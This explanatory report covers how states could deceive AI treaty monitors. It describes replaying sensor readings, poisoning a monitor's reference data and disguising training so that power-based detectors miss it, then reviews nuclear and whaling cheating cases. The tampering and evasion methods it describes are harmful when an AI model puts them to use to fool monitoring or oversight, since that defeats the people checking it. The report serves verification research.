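# Tampering with the Declarations, Sensor Feeds and Training Data of AI Treaty Monitors

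## What an AI treaty monitor would rely on, and where it could be deceived

An AI treaty monitor is software that would help check whether a state is complying with an international agreement limiting AI development. It would compare the state's formal statements about its data centres with sensor readings, records and satellite images, and flag apparent violations. No such treaty exists and nobody has built such a monitor, though researchers have been publishing designs for its parts for several years. Any design has to allow for falsified data, because the state under inspection produces much of the data or can access it before the inspectors do, and a state that is cheating has a strong motive to falsify it.

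### A 100-megawatt data centre

A hypothetical data centre draws 100 megawatts of electricity. Its host state (the state under inspection, including the companies that operate its facilities) has filed a declaration, a formal statement of what the site contains and does. According to the declaration, the chips only run finished AI models to answer users. The agreement permits that without limit but requires every party to declare large training runs. The inspectorate, the body that checks compliance, must decide whether to believe the declaration. The rule on training runs resembles one in a reference case that War on the Rocks published in 2026, in which the United States and China must declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation.

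An AI model is a very large set of numbers called weights. During training, which takes weeks or months, chips repeatedly run examples through the model, compute how wrong the output was, work backwards to find how each weight contributed to the error, and adjust the weights. Inference is the use of the finished model and does not change the weights. The backward step takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward one, according to *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026), so training differs physically from inference. But most chips that run AI can also train it, according to the *Summary* of verification methods by MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours an international halt to the most advanced AI development), so counting the chips at a site would not show which they are doing.

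It would settle how much they could do. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, equate 10 megawatts with about 10,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that often serves as a unit of measure, so the site holds roughly 100,000. Proposals often set the limit as a number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the single arithmetic steps of a computation. A US executive order in force from October 2023 to January 2025 obliged developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. Suppose the treaty borrows that figure, and suppose each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40% of an H100's peak. Then the whole site would reach the threshold in

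10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 million seconds,

or about 29 days. A tenth of the site would need some 290 days, while the other nine-tenths honestly served users. The partial diversion is the harder one to catch.

The main reason to limit computing power, when the worry is about what AI systems can do, is that inspectors can find it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider the alternatives less suitable because electricity has too many other uses, and data and algorithms take up too little physical space. AI chips also have a very narrow supply chain. Koopmanschap and Barten note that one company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Computing power is a rough proxy for danger, and it gets rougher as algorithms improve. Baker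 and colleagues doubt that any fixed limit could hold indefinitely.

### How a monitoring model learns, and its two errors

A monitoring model is a machine-learning system that reads declarations, sensor data or images and flags possible violations. It learns its rules from examples instead of having them written by hand, and there are two rather different ways to choose those examples.

Rahman and Tajdari ran training, inference and other computing 1,404 times on Nvidia chips and took nine readings every second, including power draw, temperature and memory use. Readings that equipment sends out automatically are called telemetry. A random forest, an algorithm that combines the predictions of 400 decision trees, then learned from the labelled data which patterns indicate training. It outputs a probability, and a human has to choose the probability at which the alarm sounds.

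Lowering the threshold reduces missed violations, where the model classifies training as permitted work, but increases false alarms, where it flags permitted work. In the main test, the model caught 98.9% of training runs and wrongly flagged 3.06% of everything else. If the 100-megawatt site ran only permitted work and the same false-alarm rate applied to each chip, the model would be flagging about 3,000 chips at any moment. An inspectorate could not investigate them all, so it would have to raise the threshold or ignore alarms that do not persist, and either change would make it somewhat easier to hide a violation.

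In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) attached a probe to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current. A detection model learned only from recordings of declared, permitted work: generating text, reading prompts and idling. It then scored each five-second stretch of new signal by how much it differed from those recordings. Kimpson used separate recordings of declared work to set a threshold that only 5% of their stretches exceeded, and an alarm required three flagged stretches out of five. Although the model had learned from no examples of training, it caught all 188 episodes of training that Kimpson had inserted between spells of inference, and it raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. Inspectors using this method would not need to guess in advance how the host state will cheat, but they would need good recordings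 of permitted work, known as reference data.

### Who supplies the inputs

A monitor for the 100-megawatt site could draw on six kinds of input.

| Input | Content | Who produces it | Who could alter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Number of chips, owner, type of work | Host state | Host state, at will |
| Utility and facility records | Electricity supplied, permits, equipment purchases | Grid company, local authorities, suppliers | Host state, for bodies under its law; much less easily for foreign suppliers |
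| Chip telemetry | Power, temperature, chip and memory use | The chips, through the operator's software | Operator, unless special hardware prevents it |
| External meter | Current or power on a supply cable | Inspectorate's instrument on the host's premises | Anyone who can open the instrument or reach its data link |
| Cameras | Chips and people entering or leaving | Inspectorate's instrument on the host's premises | The same people, plus whoever arranges the scene in front of the lens |
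| Satellite imagery | Buildings, cooling equipment, construction | Other states or commercial firms | Whoever handles the files; the host state can change only what is on the ground |

When the operator owns the machines, chip telemetry is closer to another statement by the operator than to a measurement. It is the input most likely to mislead a newcomer because it looks like measurement. Rahman and Tajdari state explicitly that their results hold only if hardware stops the operator from switching the counters off, changing their values or feeding invented readings into the monitor.

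*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) argues for an external meter mainly because it avoids that dependence. The host state still has some influence over the reading, because the power supplies and any energy storage between the chips and the meter belong to the operator. The paper's basic model assumes that this equipment passes the signal through unchanged.

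Satellites would find the site easily. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable detection at around 10 megawatts, a tenth of the site's size. But images of the roof and cooling plant cannot show whether the site is used for training or inference, so satellites matter more for finding undeclared sites. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari propose that a future treaty base its routine monitoring on power-grid data, chip-export data, patterns of cloud use and voluntary telemetry, backed by on-site inspections. If the host state imports its chips, only the export data would come largely from outside that state.

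### Three points of falsification

The easiest way for a host state to deceive the monitor is to file a false declaration. The state can describe training as inference, understate the number of chips or leave out a second building. This takes no technical skill, and it works unless other data contradict the declaration.

An operator who falsifies the sensor stream sends the inspectorate readings that differ from what the instrument would have recorded. The operator might invent readings, or send genuine readings from last month's inference while the chips train, which is known as replay. Digital signatures, which tie data to a particular device, make some of this harder.

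The training data are a less obvious target, because the damage happens before monitoring starts. In Kimpson's method, the reference data come from the operator's own chips. He found that if the recordings leave out a kind of declared work, the monitor raises false alarms on that work. With idling missing, it was in alarm for 99.97% of the time that the chip was idle, which any inspector would notice. If the operator secretly trains while the inspectorate is recording, the monitor can miss hidden training and still raise no alarm on declared work, so from outside it looks like a working monitor at an honest site. Inspectors can test for this with a positive control, feeding the monitor a known example of training to see whether it reacts, but Kimpson found that some corrupted monitors pass.

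An operator can disguise the activity itself instead of falsifying data about it. When thousands of chips train together, they compute, pause to exchange results and compute again, about once a second, and the site's power draw rises and falls in step. Inference has no such regular pattern. In simulations, Kimpson and colleagues let the operator vary the amount of work in each step, which made the pattern less regular. In that scenario the meter works, the seals are intact, any signature would be valid and every reading is true, but the monitor may still miss the training.

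In small-scale training tests, disguising a run with enough variation to defeat the detector required 93% to 267% more computing to reach the same result. If that carried over to the 100-megawatt site, a 29-day run would take 56 to 106 days, giving the inspectorate that much longer to notice. Replaying recorded sensor readings takes no extra computing. The distinction between disguising activity and falsifying data is less clear when an operator trains a model during the reference recording, because this corrupts the monitor's training data without altering any readings.

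### Proposed systems of verification

Baker and colleagues offer a framework for combining such checks. It divides the task into declared and undeclared computing, each with two claims that the inspectorate must verify. For declared computing, the work must be what the state says it is, and it must comply with the rules. At the example site, this means checking whether the chips really generate the answers in the log and whether the models they serve have passed any required tests. For undeclared computing, known data centres must not be doing undeclared work, and there must be no hidden data centres. Here the inspectorate would check whether some of the site's chips train models at night and whether the state has another site elsewhere. A state that wants to cheat will falsify whichever claim gives it the best chance of escaping detection, so the system as a whole is about as strong as its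 weakest check.

The framework then describes six layers of verification:

- security features inside the chips, which could log what the chips do
- network taps, devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- analog sensors such as power meters, combined with checks that declared work adds up to the computing the sensors indicate
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

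A complete version of any layer should be able to check all four claims, with satellite images serving only as a supplement. The layers use largely independent mechanisms, as Baker and colleagues say, but they all face the same opponent. The host state holds the chips, owns the building around the taps and meters, and has legal power over the staff. The intelligence layer depends least on the state's cooperation. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the chip, tap and sensor layers until much more research is done.

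*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) organises the problem by policy goal: locating AI chips, verifying that known chips are not carrying out a large training run, and verifying that tests of AI models are authentic. The example falls under the second goal, for which the paper's approach is compute accounting. The operator keeps a register of what its chips did, the inspectorate re-runs a sample of that work on computers both sides trust, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours remain unaccounted for to allow a violation. At the example site, unaccounted chip-hours would have to be well below 10% of the total, since a tenth of the chips could complete a threshold run in under ten months.

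They also suggest physically limiting bandwidth. Groups of, say, 128 chips would have fast links among themselves but a slow connection to the outside, sufficient for text answers but not for the data that large-scale training must exchange. They doubt that inspectors could recognise training from power consumption if the opponent were a state, unless they had temporary access to the code. More generally, they advise that access can substitute for technology, because inspectors who can walk in, count chips and install cameras need fewer sophisticated instruments.

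### What exists in late 2026

Diplomacy has not yet produced limits on AI. In September, the United States and China agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In November, the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on AI supply chains, which does not address verification. A US–China mechanism for notifying each other of serious AI incidents was still not operating then, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen and, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). No written statement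 from the talks includes this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and Trump used the trip to declare his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation". None of these reported understandings caps training or admits inspectors. An agreement that would do both, under a coalition led by the two countries, remains a proposal (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

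The technology is at the pilot stage. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, Amodo describes its own project, a system on one rack of H200s that taps network traffic and recomputes declared work. It also describes a testbed of H100 servers at the startup Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team tries to break the safeguards. This account comes from the builders themselves. Other parts of the technology are less developed, and *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a method for one of them, recording everything that passes between a cluster and the outside world. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) conclude in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that practical arrangements need further research and testing.

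No working AI treaty monitor exists to study, so evidence about deceiving one is indirect. Older treaties provide cases of real cheating and real inspections, but the inspectors were looking for different things. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that sarin has no civilian use, whereas one cluster of chips can train both medical models and cyberweapons. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that the nuclear regime took decades to build and still has gaps. Field experience with seals, cameras and unattended instruments comes from actual sites, but includes only the tampering that somebody noticed. Theoretical results are exact, but they apply only to opponents who behave as assumed. Laboratory experiments are small or synthetic. Kimpson used one chip, Kimpson and colleagues simulated a data centre, and neither experiment involved a state trying to defeat the monitoring.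 Analyses of proposed designs address AI monitoring directly, but nobody has yet finished or seriously attacked most of the equipment they describe.

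## False nuclear declarations in North Korea, Iraq and Iran

North Korea, Iraq and Iran each gave international inspectors a false account of secret nuclear work, and in each case the inspectors found evidence that contradicted it. These cases are the nearest precedent for a false declaration about data centres, because the host state wrote the declaration, controlled the buildings and had time to prepare. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states without nuclear weapons do not divert nuclear material to make them, inspected nuclear work in all three countries. In Iraq, a second body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), dealt with missiles and with chemical and biological weapons, and the biological weapons programme is the most instructive part of the Iraqi case.

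A declaration can misdescribe something inspectors can see, or it can leave something out. The IAEA checks for these problems under the names correctness and completeness, and for decades it worked mainly on correctness. Baker (2023) points out in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that the agency's older system concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones.

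### North Korea: one separation or several

Plutonium forms in uranium fuel while a reactor runs, and a state that wants it for weapons must first separate it chemically from the used fuel. In May 1992 North Korea declared that it had done this once, in 1990, with a few damaged fuel rods at a plant in Yongbyon that it called the Radiochemical Laboratory. The declared amount of plutonium was far too small for a bomb. *North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright, 1994) gives it as about 100 grams, and *Analysis of Small Particles in Support of Big Decisions* (Heinonen, 2012), a talk by a former head of IAEA inspections, gives it as 60 grams.

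The inspectors who arrived that month asked to take swipe samples, and the operators agreed. An inspector wipes a surface with a cotton cloth, and a laboratory analyses the particles it picks up. At Yongbyon the inspectors wiped the insides of glove boxes, the sealed cabinets in which workers handle freshly purified plutonium. They also sampled the plutonium itself and the waste.

The swipes could be dated because plutonium-241, one form of plutonium, decays into americium-241 at a known rate. Separating plutonium removes other elements, including americium, which then builds up again as the plutonium-241 decays. The half-life of plutonium-241 is 14.325 years, according to Sturm, Richter and colleagues in *Feasibility study for the development of plutonium reference materials for age dating*. The more americium-241 a sample contains for each remaining atom of plutonium-241, the longer ago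 the plutonium was separated.

Start with N atoms of plutonium-241 at the moment of separation. After t years N × e^(−λt) of them are left, where λ = ln 2 ÷ 14.325 = 0.0484 per year. The others, N × (1 − e^(−λt)), have become americium. (Americium-241 has a half-life of about 433 years, so over a few years its own decay hardly matters.) Dividing the second quantity by the first gives

americium-241 ÷ plutonium-241 = e^(λt) − 1.

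N cancels, so the laboratory needs no idea of how much plutonium the plant produced. It measures the ratio and solves for the age, t = ln(1 + ratio) ÷ λ. The ratio is

- after one year, e^0.0484 − 1 = 0.050, or 5 atoms of americium for every 100 of plutonium-241
- after three years, e^0.1452 − 1 = 0.156, or nearly 16 for every 100.

If North Korea had separated plutonium only in the spring of 1990, every swipe sample taken in mid-1992 should have shown an age of about two years and a ratio of americium-241 to plutonium-241 near 0.10. Albright reports that the results suggested three separation efforts, in 1989, 1990 and 1991. Those dates correspond to ratios of roughly 0.16, 0.10 and 0.05, which a competent laboratory could tell apart.

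Sturm and colleagues warn that the method can mislead when a sample is a mixture. If a cloth picks up equal amounts of plutonium-241 from a one-year-old and a three-year-old separation, the combined ratio is 0.103, which gives an age of 2.0 years. A single well-mixed sample of material from 1989 and 1991 would therefore have appeared to confirm the declared date of 1990. Swiping several surfaces reduces this risk, as does measuring other pairs of isotopes, which give independent ages that tend to disagree when the sample is a mixture.

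### Plutonium and waste that did not match

A second test relied on plutonium isotopes rather than dates. The longer fuel stays in a reactor, the larger the share of its plutonium that is plutonium-240, so plutonium and waste from the same rods should contain the same proportions. At Yongbyon, Albright writes, the share of plutonium-240 in the waste and glove boxes differed from the share in the plutonium that North Korea showed inspectors. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of interviews by the American government laboratory PNNL, a former inspector recalls that Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, compared the two to a pair of gloves that did not fit. The waste must have come from separating plutonium that the inspectors had never seen.

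North Korea said that waste from a small experiment in 1975 had mixed with the newer waste, and that the IAEA had misjudged how unevenly the reactor irradiated its fuel. According to Albright, some American and IAEA officials thought this might account for a few of the inconsistencies, though not for the glove-box measurements. North Korea supplied few of the operating records that could have settled the matter.

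The samples showed that the declaration was wrong, but not by how much. The extra plutonium amounted to at most a few tens of grams if it came from a small research reactor, but could be kilograms if it came from the main Yongbyon reactor. That reactor had stopped for about 70 days in 1989, and Albright estimated that the operators could have removed between half and all of its fuel in that time, and with it 7 to 14 kilograms of plutonium. He estimated that North Korea might already have separated 6 to 13 kilograms in total, enough for one or perhaps two weapons.

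Waste was the obvious place to look for the answer. In the autumn of 1992, member states gave the IAEA information about two undeclared sites near the plant. American satellite photographs taken over several years showed one site first with a pattern of round and square holes typical of waste stores at Soviet-supplied reactors, and later with landscaped earth. At the other site, somebody had piled soil around the lower floor of a two-storey building. Inspectors had visited that building in September, before they received this information, but they saw a single storey and had no equipment for finding a basement.

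An American official told Albright that the camouflage dated from shortly before the inspections began. North Korea had therefore hidden what it expected inspectors to look for. Former officials interviewed by PNNL judged that it let inspectors wipe the glove boxes because it did not know what laboratory analysis of the cloth could reveal. The agency had only just acquired the technique, through its work in Iraq.

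### The request that North Korea refused

The first inconsistencies emerged in July 1992, two months after inspections began. Talks and further sampling followed until 9 February 1993, when Blix asked for a special inspection. The safeguards agreement lets the agency seek access to additional information and places if what the state has provided is inadequate. According to the *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), North Korea objected that the sites were military and that the agency was using information from a third party. The agency answered that its own samples had already cast doubt on the declaration, so it could not ignore what it had learned about the sites. Without those samples, North Korea could have presented the request as merely foreign espionage.

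The agency's governing board supported the request on 25 February. North Korea announced on 12 March that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and on 1 April the board found it in non-compliance. The inspectors had discredited the declaration in less than a year, but they never got into the two sites.

The inspectors then lost another source of evidence. In 1994 North Korea had to unload the main reactor, and the agency wanted a few hundred rods from known positions in the core, because their irradiation would reveal whether they had been there since 1986. North Korea rejected the proposal and began unloading without the measures the agency had requested, working around the clock with a second, previously unknown machine. It offered samples from the storage pond instead, but the agency refused because it could not use rods from unknown positions to reconstruct the reactor's history.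 Fischer (1997) records in *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA* that the agency still could not verify the original declaration at the end of 1995. An agreement with the United States had postponed the question until new reactors were well under construction, which never happened. North Korea removed the agency's seals and cameras in 2002 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, and its 1992 plutonium declaration remains unverified.

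### Iraq: enrichment and growth media

After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council required Iraq to declare its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. Iraq at first denied having a nuclear weapons programme. In June 1991 inspectors photographed trucks carrying calutrons, large electromagnetic machines that separate the uranium isotope usable in bombs, and in July Iraq admitted to an enrichment programme. IAEA inspectors had visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites for years without discovering it.

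Iraq used its army to clear the evidence. A former official told PNNL that soldiers stripped the sites of equipment, buried it in the desert and blew it up. Inspectors later dug it up, and particles on the wreckage linked the machines to specific buildings, including some where Iraq had denied any nuclear work. UNSCOM (1997) described the wider policy as "systematic concealment, denial and masking".

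Iraq had to file what the UN called a "full, final and complete disclosure" for each weapons area, but it filed several that were not full, final or complete. It initially denied having any offensive biological programme, and inspections did not immediately disprove this. An early report, quoted in a chronology by CBW Events, concluded that a plant called al Hakam could not make biological weapons because it lacked the proper containment, and that UNSCOM now knew all there was to know about Iraq's biological activities. Al Hakam was in fact Iraq's main factory for biological agents.

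UNSCOM discredited the denial by tracking Iraq's growth medium, the nutrient mixture in which bacteria are grown. Producing bacteria by the tonne requires large amounts of it. According to a compilation by the Federation of American Scientists, in autumn 1994 UNSCOM used information from inspections, Iraq and other governments to compare the growth medium Iraq had acquired with what could be accounted for. Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes, and roughly 17 tonnes were missing. Iraq said that hospital laboratories had ordered too much and that rioters had destroyed the surplus. But its hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year, so the missing medium would have lasted them at least 85 years, and growth medium spoils within a few years.

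The balance worked because foreign suppliers had their own records of the sales. Iraq could invent a use for the medium, but it could not erase those records or plausibly claim that hospitals needed such quantities. UNSCOM also gathered evidence through inspections and interviews, and by 1995 it had firmly concluded that Iraq's biological declarations were "fundamentally wrong", an assessment cited in the Iraq Inquiry, the British investigation of the 2003 war.

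On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted producing biological agents but still denied putting them into weapons. Down To Earth's *Unveiling the horrors* (1995) reported that the 17 tonnes of growth media were central to the new information. Hussein Kamel, the general who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, fled to Jordan on 8 August. Until then Iraq had explained away the lack of documents on its nuclear weapons project and centrifuge work. According to the UN (1995), it now handed over hundreds of thousands of pages. The IAEA describes how Iraqi officials led inspectors to a farm said to belong to Kamel's family, where they found more than a hundred metal trunks and boxes of documents and other material.

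According to *Information on biological weapons programme reported hidden*, UNSCOM's chairman, Rolf Ekeus, reported in October that Iraq had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents and deployed them before the war. Another disclosure concerned a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from reactor fuel under IAEA safeguards. War damage had stopped the programme before Iraq diverted any fuel, so even a correct inventory of that fuel would not have revealed the plan.

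The growth-media balance forced Iraq to admit biological production five weeks before Kamel defected. His defection then revealed the weapons and the documents, though popular accounts often credit it with exposing the programme itself. Inspectors had needed more than four years to get that far, even with powers much broader than any normal treaty grants.

### Missing records read as hidden weapons

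Iraq's concealment also made its later denials impossible to check. In 1991 it had secretly destroyed much of its stock of banned weapons without inspectors present and without keeping reliable records. UNSCOM had to verify the destruction years later, after Iraq eventually disclosed it. UNSCOM (1999) concluded that it could not draw up a biological material balance because there was "no firm basis for either side", as it did not know enough about what Iraq had produced or what it had destroyed.

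Inspectors from UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC, entered Iraq in November 2002. UNMOVIC explained that its list of unresolved issues began with those left over from 1999. The list included quantities of growth medium, chemical agents and munitions whose fate Iraq could not document. In early 2003 the American and British governments treated these gaps in Iraq's accounting as evidence that the weapons existed. Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, told the Security Council that Iraq had declared 8,500 litres of anthrax, that UNSCOM estimated it could have made 25,000, and that Iraq had not verifiably accounted for any of it. The 25,000-litre estimate was derived partly from growth media and did not measure anthrax in storage.

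Blix, who by then headed UNMOVIC, warned the council not to conclude that unaccounted-for material existed, though he did not rule it out. After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched for the weapons, found no stockpiles, and judged that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stocks in 1991. The Iraq Survey Group (2004) was troubled that Iraq had learned to make its own growth medium in the 1990s, but it found no direct evidence that Iraq had used the medium to grow anthrax after 1991.

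Invented numbers make the error easier to see. Suppose the records had a 90% chance of being missing if Iraq had kept its weapons, and an 80% chance if it had secretly destroyed them. Finding them missing then multiplies the odds of hidden weapons by 0.9 ÷ 0.8, or 1.125, so an analyst who began at 50% should move to 53%. Iraq's long history of lying could justify starting above 50%, but it did not make the missing records stronger evidence. The 1994 gap was stronger evidence, because Iraq's innocent explanation required hospitals to have used growth medium at an absurdly high rate.

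Kamel himself had given inspectors a reason for caution. UNSCOM's *Note for the File* (1995) records that he told Ekeus and an IAEA official in Amman on 22 August 1995 that Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons.

An AI inspectorate could easily repeat this mistake. If an operator scraps 2,000 chips without keeping the serial numbers, the register has the same gap as if the operator had moved them to a secret site. Requiring inspectors to witness the disposal would take much less effort than arguing ten years later about where the chips went.

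### Iran: particles and a twenty-year-old programme

In 2003 Iran told the IAEA that it had developed its centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, without testing them on nuclear material. The agency wanted to take swipe samples at Kalaye Electric, a workshop in Tehran. Iran delayed this until August and extensively refurbished the premises in the meantime, but the swipes still picked up particles of highly enriched uranium. Heinonen recalls that this finding led to revelations about Iran's enrichment work and its links to the nuclear black market of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. In October 2003, about eight months after its first statement, Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges with uranium at Kalaye.

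Iran said that the highly enriched uranium particles had arrived as contamination on second-hand centrifuge parts. In 2005 the agency compared them with samples from Pakistani components, and the results largely supported that explanation. Iran had lied about testing centrifuges, but there was little support for the more alarming inference that it had made this near-weapons-grade uranium itself. The agency needed reference samples from another country to distinguish contamination from Iranian production.

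The second Iranian dispute moved much more slowly. In 2018 Israel, which had removed part of Iran's nuclear archive, publicly identified a warehouse at Turquzabad, near Tehran. Satellite images showed that Iran was emptying it. IAEA inspectors took samples there in early 2019 and found particles of processed uranium that matched nothing Iran had declared. For months in 2020, Iran refused inspectors access to two other places, Varamin and Marivan. When it let them take samples, those also contained uranium particles. The agency later accepted that an old mine and laboratory could explain the particles at Marivan and closed that part of the inquiry.

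The agency found no credible explanation for the rest. At the board's request, it delivered a comprehensive report in May 2025. It concluded that Varamin, Turquzabad and a third site, Lavisan-Shian, had belonged to an undeclared, structured nuclear programme that ran until the early 2000s, and that Iran had used undeclared nuclear material in some of the work. On 12 June the board voted by 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, that Iran was in breach of its safeguards obligations. The vote came six years after the first samples at Turquzabad and about twenty years after the programme ended.

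Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined in nine days later. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency in July. In November 2025 the agency still could not verify about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, most of the way to weapons grade, which it had measured regularly until the attacks. Inspectors now needed to learn where Iran's uranium was, rather than what Iran had done around 2000, and the old samples could not show its location.

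### How much of this would carry over to data centres

Surprise helped inspectors in North Korea, but their lasting advantage is that microscopic contamination is extremely hard to clean up. A former IAEA official told PNNL that when the agency offered member states the full results of its sampling trials in 1995, only two delegates came to his office to read them, an Iranian and an Israeli. Iran therefore had access to detailed information about the method eight years before Kalaye, and its refurbishment still failed to remove the particles. Syria went further, demolishing the remains of a suspected reactor and clearing the ground after Israel bombed it in 2007, yet Heinonen reports that inspectors found uranium particles when they took samples the following June.

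A training run uses electricity and produces heat, but once it ends the chips contain no obvious equivalent of americium that an inspector could use to date the run. Inspectors would have to rely mainly on recordings made during the run and any files the operator had failed to delete. Early and continuous measurement is therefore more important than it was at Yongbyon, where inspectors could still reconstruct some of what had happened a year or more earlier.

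The use of outside sources carries over better to AI monitoring. Foreign suppliers' records exposed Iraq's imports of growth media, satellite photographs showed the buried building in North Korea, and components from Pakistan explained the uranium particles found in Iran. The host state could not alter any of this evidence. If a country imports its AI chips, inspectors could similarly use sales records held abroad to find out how many chips had arrived, though not how they were used.

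The slow pace of inspections is a more serious difficulty. At the 100-megawatt data centre described earlier, a prohibited training run could finish in 29 days. In North Korea, which was a quick case, the first inconsistencies appeared after two months and the formal request for access came after nine. At that pace, an AI inspectorate would still be investigating after the model had been trained, and the host state could already have copied it elsewhere.

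None of this shows how often inspectors miss a false declaration. Baker finds that the strongest nuclear verification systems have no known major failures and detected the few serious violations they are known to have faced. But if inspectors have caught five cheats, the historical record looks the same whether there were five or twenty. Heinonen notes that by the end of 2011 the IAEA had concluded that all nuclear material in 58 countries was in peaceful use, but the agency relied partly on the same sampling methods, so a state that had learned to defeat them could be among the 58.

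## False whaling and ozone reports, and what exposed them

From 1948, the Soviet Union filed false counts with the International Whaling Commission (IWC), the body that sets catch limits under a 1946 convention. It cheated for about thirty years without any government formally accusing it, and its true figures came out afterwards. Such a case is rarer than those known from nuclear inspection, where inspectors know only about the cheats they caught. Under the whaling convention's self-reporting system, whalers recorded the number, species, sex, length and location of the whales they killed, and their governments passed the figures to a central statistics bureau.

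The treaties that protect the ozone layer also rely on national reports, but scientists can check those reports by measuring the controlled gases in the atmosphere, thousands of kilometres from any factory. In the 2010s, these measurements revealed hidden production of a banned gas.

### What the Soviet fleets killed and what they reported

Ivashchenko and Clapham estimate in *Too Much Is Never Enough* that Soviet whalers killed 534,119 whales and left 178,726 of them out of their reports.

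| Species and ocean | Reported | Killed |
|---|---|---|
| Humpback, Antarctic | 2,710 | 48,721 |
| Sperm, Antarctic | 74,834 | 116,147 |
| Minke, Antarctic | 17,079 | 49,905 |
| Sei, Antarctic | 33,001 | 59,327 |
| Blue and pygmy blue, Antarctic | 3,651 | 13,035 |
| Southern right, Antarctic | 4 | 3,368 |
| Fin, Antarctic | 52,931 | 44,960 |
| Sperm, North Pacific | 132,505 | 157,680 |
| Right, North Pacific | 11 | 681 |
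| Sei, North Pacific | 11,363 | 7,698 |

The Antarctic figures cover 1946 to 1986 and the North Pacific figures 1948 to 1979, but much of the damage came in a few years around 1960, after the Soviet Union began adding large new fleets. In two Antarctic seasons, from 1959 to 1961, two fleets killed about 25,000 humpbacks, roughly nine times what the country reported for 1946 to 1986. In 1964–65 the Antarctic fleets took 1,018 blue, 4,489 humpback and 350 right whales, though the IWC had by then fully protected all three. In the North Pacific the sperm whale catch rose from 3,269 in 1961 to 15,205 in 1966.

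The Soviet Union reported killing more fin whales than it did, and in the North Pacific it also overreported sei whales. Ivashchenko and Clapham are not sure why. The fleets may have had to account for the oil and meat they delivered, and reported extra whales of a legal species to explain products that came from protected ones. In that case, an inspector who compared reported whales with reported oil would have found nothing wrong.

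### Why a true set of records existed

Moscow gave each fleet a production target, and crews that met it earned a bonus of 25% to 60% of their salary. The next year's target was often the level they had just reached. Soviet planners needed accurate numbers for this system, so scientists and state inspectors on board wrote candid reports, which the government classified. Inspectors on one North Pacific fleet recorded in 1966 that it had caught 4,391 of its 6,006 whales, or 73%, in violation of the whaling rules, and had still missed its target. A report from the 1961–62 season cites an estimate, presented at a meeting in Moscow, that 60% of the Soviet Antarctic catch was illegal.

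Disclosing these reports was a crime in the Soviet Union. After it collapsed, the Russian biologist Alexei Yablokov admitted the campaign before 1,500 scientists at an international conference, according to the foreword to Alfred Berzin's memoir, *The Truth About Soviet Whaling*. *Soviet illegal whaling* (Ivashchenko, Clapham and Brownell, 2011) describes how some Soviet biologists had kept secret material from the period, which they and their colleagues used to replace most of the false Antarctic figures. Correcting the North Pacific figures took longer. Clapham told the Vashon Beachcomber that Ivashchenko, his wife, had spent "endless hours" in state archives in Vladivostok to find the true catches.

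Insiders provided the fullest exposure of the whaling fraud, but only decades after the worst of the killing, when the state that had ordered it no longer existed. A state cheating on an AI treaty at scale would probably also need accurate internal records to schedule the use of its chips, but inspectors might not see them in time.

### The observers

Norway first proposed international observers on whaling ships in 1954, and the scheme began only in 1972. Some of the delay came from IWC procedure and from Norway and the Netherlands leaving the convention for a few years, but the Soviet Union also stalled repeatedly. It refused talks while any Antarctic whaling nation remained outside the convention, then insisted that observers on its ships come from communist countries, and later demanded a new division of national quotas before it would accept the scheme. Its own scientists predicted in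 their 1961–62 report that with observers aboard, humpbacks would "disappear from the catch completely".

Illegal whaling continued after the observers finally arrived. The Soviet Union and Japan exchanged observers, even though Japan was buying Soviet whale meat. Ivashchenko and Clapham report that Japanese observers knew about some illegal catches and were complicit in them. *What's the catch?*, a study of Japanese sperm whale records, points out that even an honest observer was only one person on a ship that worked around the clock. According to Hakai Magazine's *Industrial Whaling of the 20th Century Was Worse Than We Thought*, the crew of a catcher boat with a forbidden whale would radio the factory ship, whose crew kept the observer busy for the half hour it took to cut the animal up. Soviet whalers killed at least 17 blue whales in the observer scheme's first year.

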